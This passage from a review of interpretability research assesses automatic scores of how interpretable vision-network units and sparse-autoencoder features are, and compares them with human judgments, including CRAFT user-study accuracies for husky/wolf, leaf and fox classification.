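*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a unit by the average similarity between pairs of the five photographs that activate it most. Its main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in another network.

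To check the measure against people, the researchers applied it to the forced-choice task, picking whichever new photograph was most similar to any of the nine strong examples. For ResNet-50, they measured agreement with human choices by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones. The measure is therefore least reliable in the deep layers that are hardest to read.

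For this reason, Klindt and colleagues applied it mainly to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Directions found by k-means clustering scored higher than single channels and directions from PCA, NMF and a small sparse autoencoder. In the trials of ICE, however, people recognised NMF groups at least as well as k-means clusters. The networks and layers were different, so the results do not directly contradict each other. A more serious problem is that clusters also scored higher than channels in untrained networks, so a high score can come from similarities between images that the network never learned to use.

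*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced another automatic score that correlates well with human results. According to Colin and colleagues, the score compares the new images with the examples, and a classifier uses the similarities to predict the right answer. The project's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks. It also puts VGG-16 slightly ahead of ResNet-50, at 89.3% against 87.4%. People found ResNet-50 easier once they saw dictionary features, so even an accurate score for channels may rank networks misleadingly.

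*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score for sparse autoencoders. The score averages the similarity of all pairs of images in a large collection, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. If three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0, only the pair made of the first two counts. A separate network, usually DINOv2, produces a vector for each image, and the similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

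A test of the score used 1,000 questions and 71 people. Each question showed two sets of images that excited two different units, and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can thus separate very clear units from very mixed ones, but small differences in score mean almost nothing to a viewer.

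In several layers of CLIP, the best single channel scored 0.01, while the best feature of the largest dictionaries scored 1.00. These are the highest scores, so they don't describe a typical feature. A dictionary with 64 times as many features as channels could also contain some that score very high because they respond to only a few nearly identical images.

The result also depends on which network is used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) compared DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 and found that some inflate the score, because their vectors all point in similar directions. If two unrelated photographs typically have a similarity of 0.6, a unit that responds to unrelated photographs will score about 0.6, so scores from different networks cannot be compared without a correction.

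### From single units to the network's answer

The forced-choice task presents one unit at a time, so a person could get every trial for mixed4d right and still be unable to tell which of the layer's 528 channels matter for a photograph or how they combine. The task also provides little information about location, because a convolutional channel's activation is usually averaged over the whole grid. To test a whole-layer display directly, researchers could show people six groups with their maps, cover part of the photograph, and ask which groups would weaken and whether the label would change.

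Trials of CRAFT came closer to this by testing whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new photographs. The trials used three classification problems: huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias to discover; leaves from a palaeobotany collection, which are hard for non-experts; and two species of fox, which the classifier often confused. The table gives participants' average accuracy over three sessions, calculated from Fel and colleagues' results.

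| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| CRAFT's groups, without maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT's groups, with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

For huskies and wolves, people got about as much help from a heat map, which showed where the evidence was, as from a set of groups, which showed what it was. The two together helped much more, which directly supports displays that combine channels with positions. For leaves, the maps added only 1.5 percentage points, and a plain map of pixel derivatives did almost as well as the complete method, at 84.8%.

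For the foxes, no method gave a real improvement, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none. The groups may have drawn their attention to features that seemed meaningful but did not distinguish the classifier's two answers. A person who recognises a group therefore may not be able to use it to predict the network's answer, particularly in the confusing cases where an explanation would be most useful.
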